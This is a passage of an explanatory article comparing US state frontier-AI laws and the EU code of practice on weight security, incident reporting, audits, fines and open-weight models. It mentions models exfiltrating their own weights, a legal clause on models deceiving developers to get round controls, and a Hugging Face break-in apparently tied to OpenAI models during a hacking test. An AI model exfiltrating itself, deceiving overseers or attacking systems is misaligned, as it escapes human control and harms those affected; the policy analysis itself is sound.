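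The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones that the commitment may end only a few months after a leading model's release. The code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A closed model could be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro in general but much better at hacking, and its developer would have to decide whether it was still worth protecting.

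### When a developer has to report stolen weights

In all three states, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. It might not have to report the theft even then, because it might never learn that the attacker had used its model.

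SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes theft that causes property damage or loss. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not require the company to report the theft. SB 1047 would have gone further by treating the theft, accidental release or escape of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and requiring the developer to report it within 72 hours.

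Under the European code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The "(self-)" covers a model copying its own weights out of the company. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The rule refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", which fits a model attacking a system better than a thief stealing a model, but it probably covers both because the code explicitly mentions exfiltration.

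Whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported depends on the definition used. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so most of California's definition would not apply, though the clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls might. That clause excludes tests designed to produce such deception, but OpenAI's test was about hacking, so the case is arguable. The code would more clearly have required a report, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

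### Audits, fines and enforcement so far

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer has to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and requires the auditor to judge whether the company has substantially complied. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

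The auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. This would still be a real improvement for weight security, because outsiders can seldom tell at present whether a company has put in place the protections it describes. An auditor could find that a company does not encrypt its weights as it promised, although nobody would have to require encryption in the first place.

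The American fines are small for the companies concerned. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. In the states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms this for Illinois. The Commission has stronger tools than fines. It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

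No fine under any of the four laws was publicly known by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, because New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force and the Commission has had power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. California's law has been in force since January, but its incident reports are confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first anonymised summary on 1 January 2027. Because the law defines an incident so narrowly, the summary may contain very little, even though there were several serious accidents in 2026.

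### Open weights and people who modify them

None of the four laws prohibits a company from publishing a model's weights. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the developer does not charge for them or restrict commercial use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a large open-weight model has the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as the developer of a hosted one.

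The code requires safeguards to suit the way the company releases the model and to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which is a demanding standard for an open-weight model. The code suggests keeping the weights private at first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Once the company publishes them, its duty to protect them from theft ends. The code also says that a company should withdraw or recall a model if its risk becomes unacceptable, but after publishing the weights, the company could withdraw only its own copies.

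The state laws have no separate rules for open weights. Their definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing the weights of a frontier model requires the same report as opening a hosted service. The report must state any restrictions on use, but the developer does not have to make sure people obey them or track what happens to the copies.

A person who modifies somebody else's model rarely takes on the duties of a developer. In the EU, they do so if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a case the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the limit as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Anyone who exceeds it must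 meet all the duties for such models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the limit does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes always count as part of the same model.

Several groups could together make a large change to a model without any of them reaching the limit. If three groups in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have 90% more training compute than the original, but apparently none of them would count as its provider.

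The California and New York laws cover a person who has used enough compute "to train the frontier model". The most natural reading is that only the person's own compute counts, so a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model does not have to add the compute the original developer used. Illinois's definition is shorter but probably has the same effect. This protects small companies that adapt open models for harmless purposes.

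It also leaves out the modifications that matter most for misuse, because people can usually remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than any of these limits. Someone who made and published a dangerous version of an open model in this way would have no duties as a developer under any of the four laws. The authorities might be able to punish that person under other laws for any resulting harm, but only if they could find out who had made the modified version.
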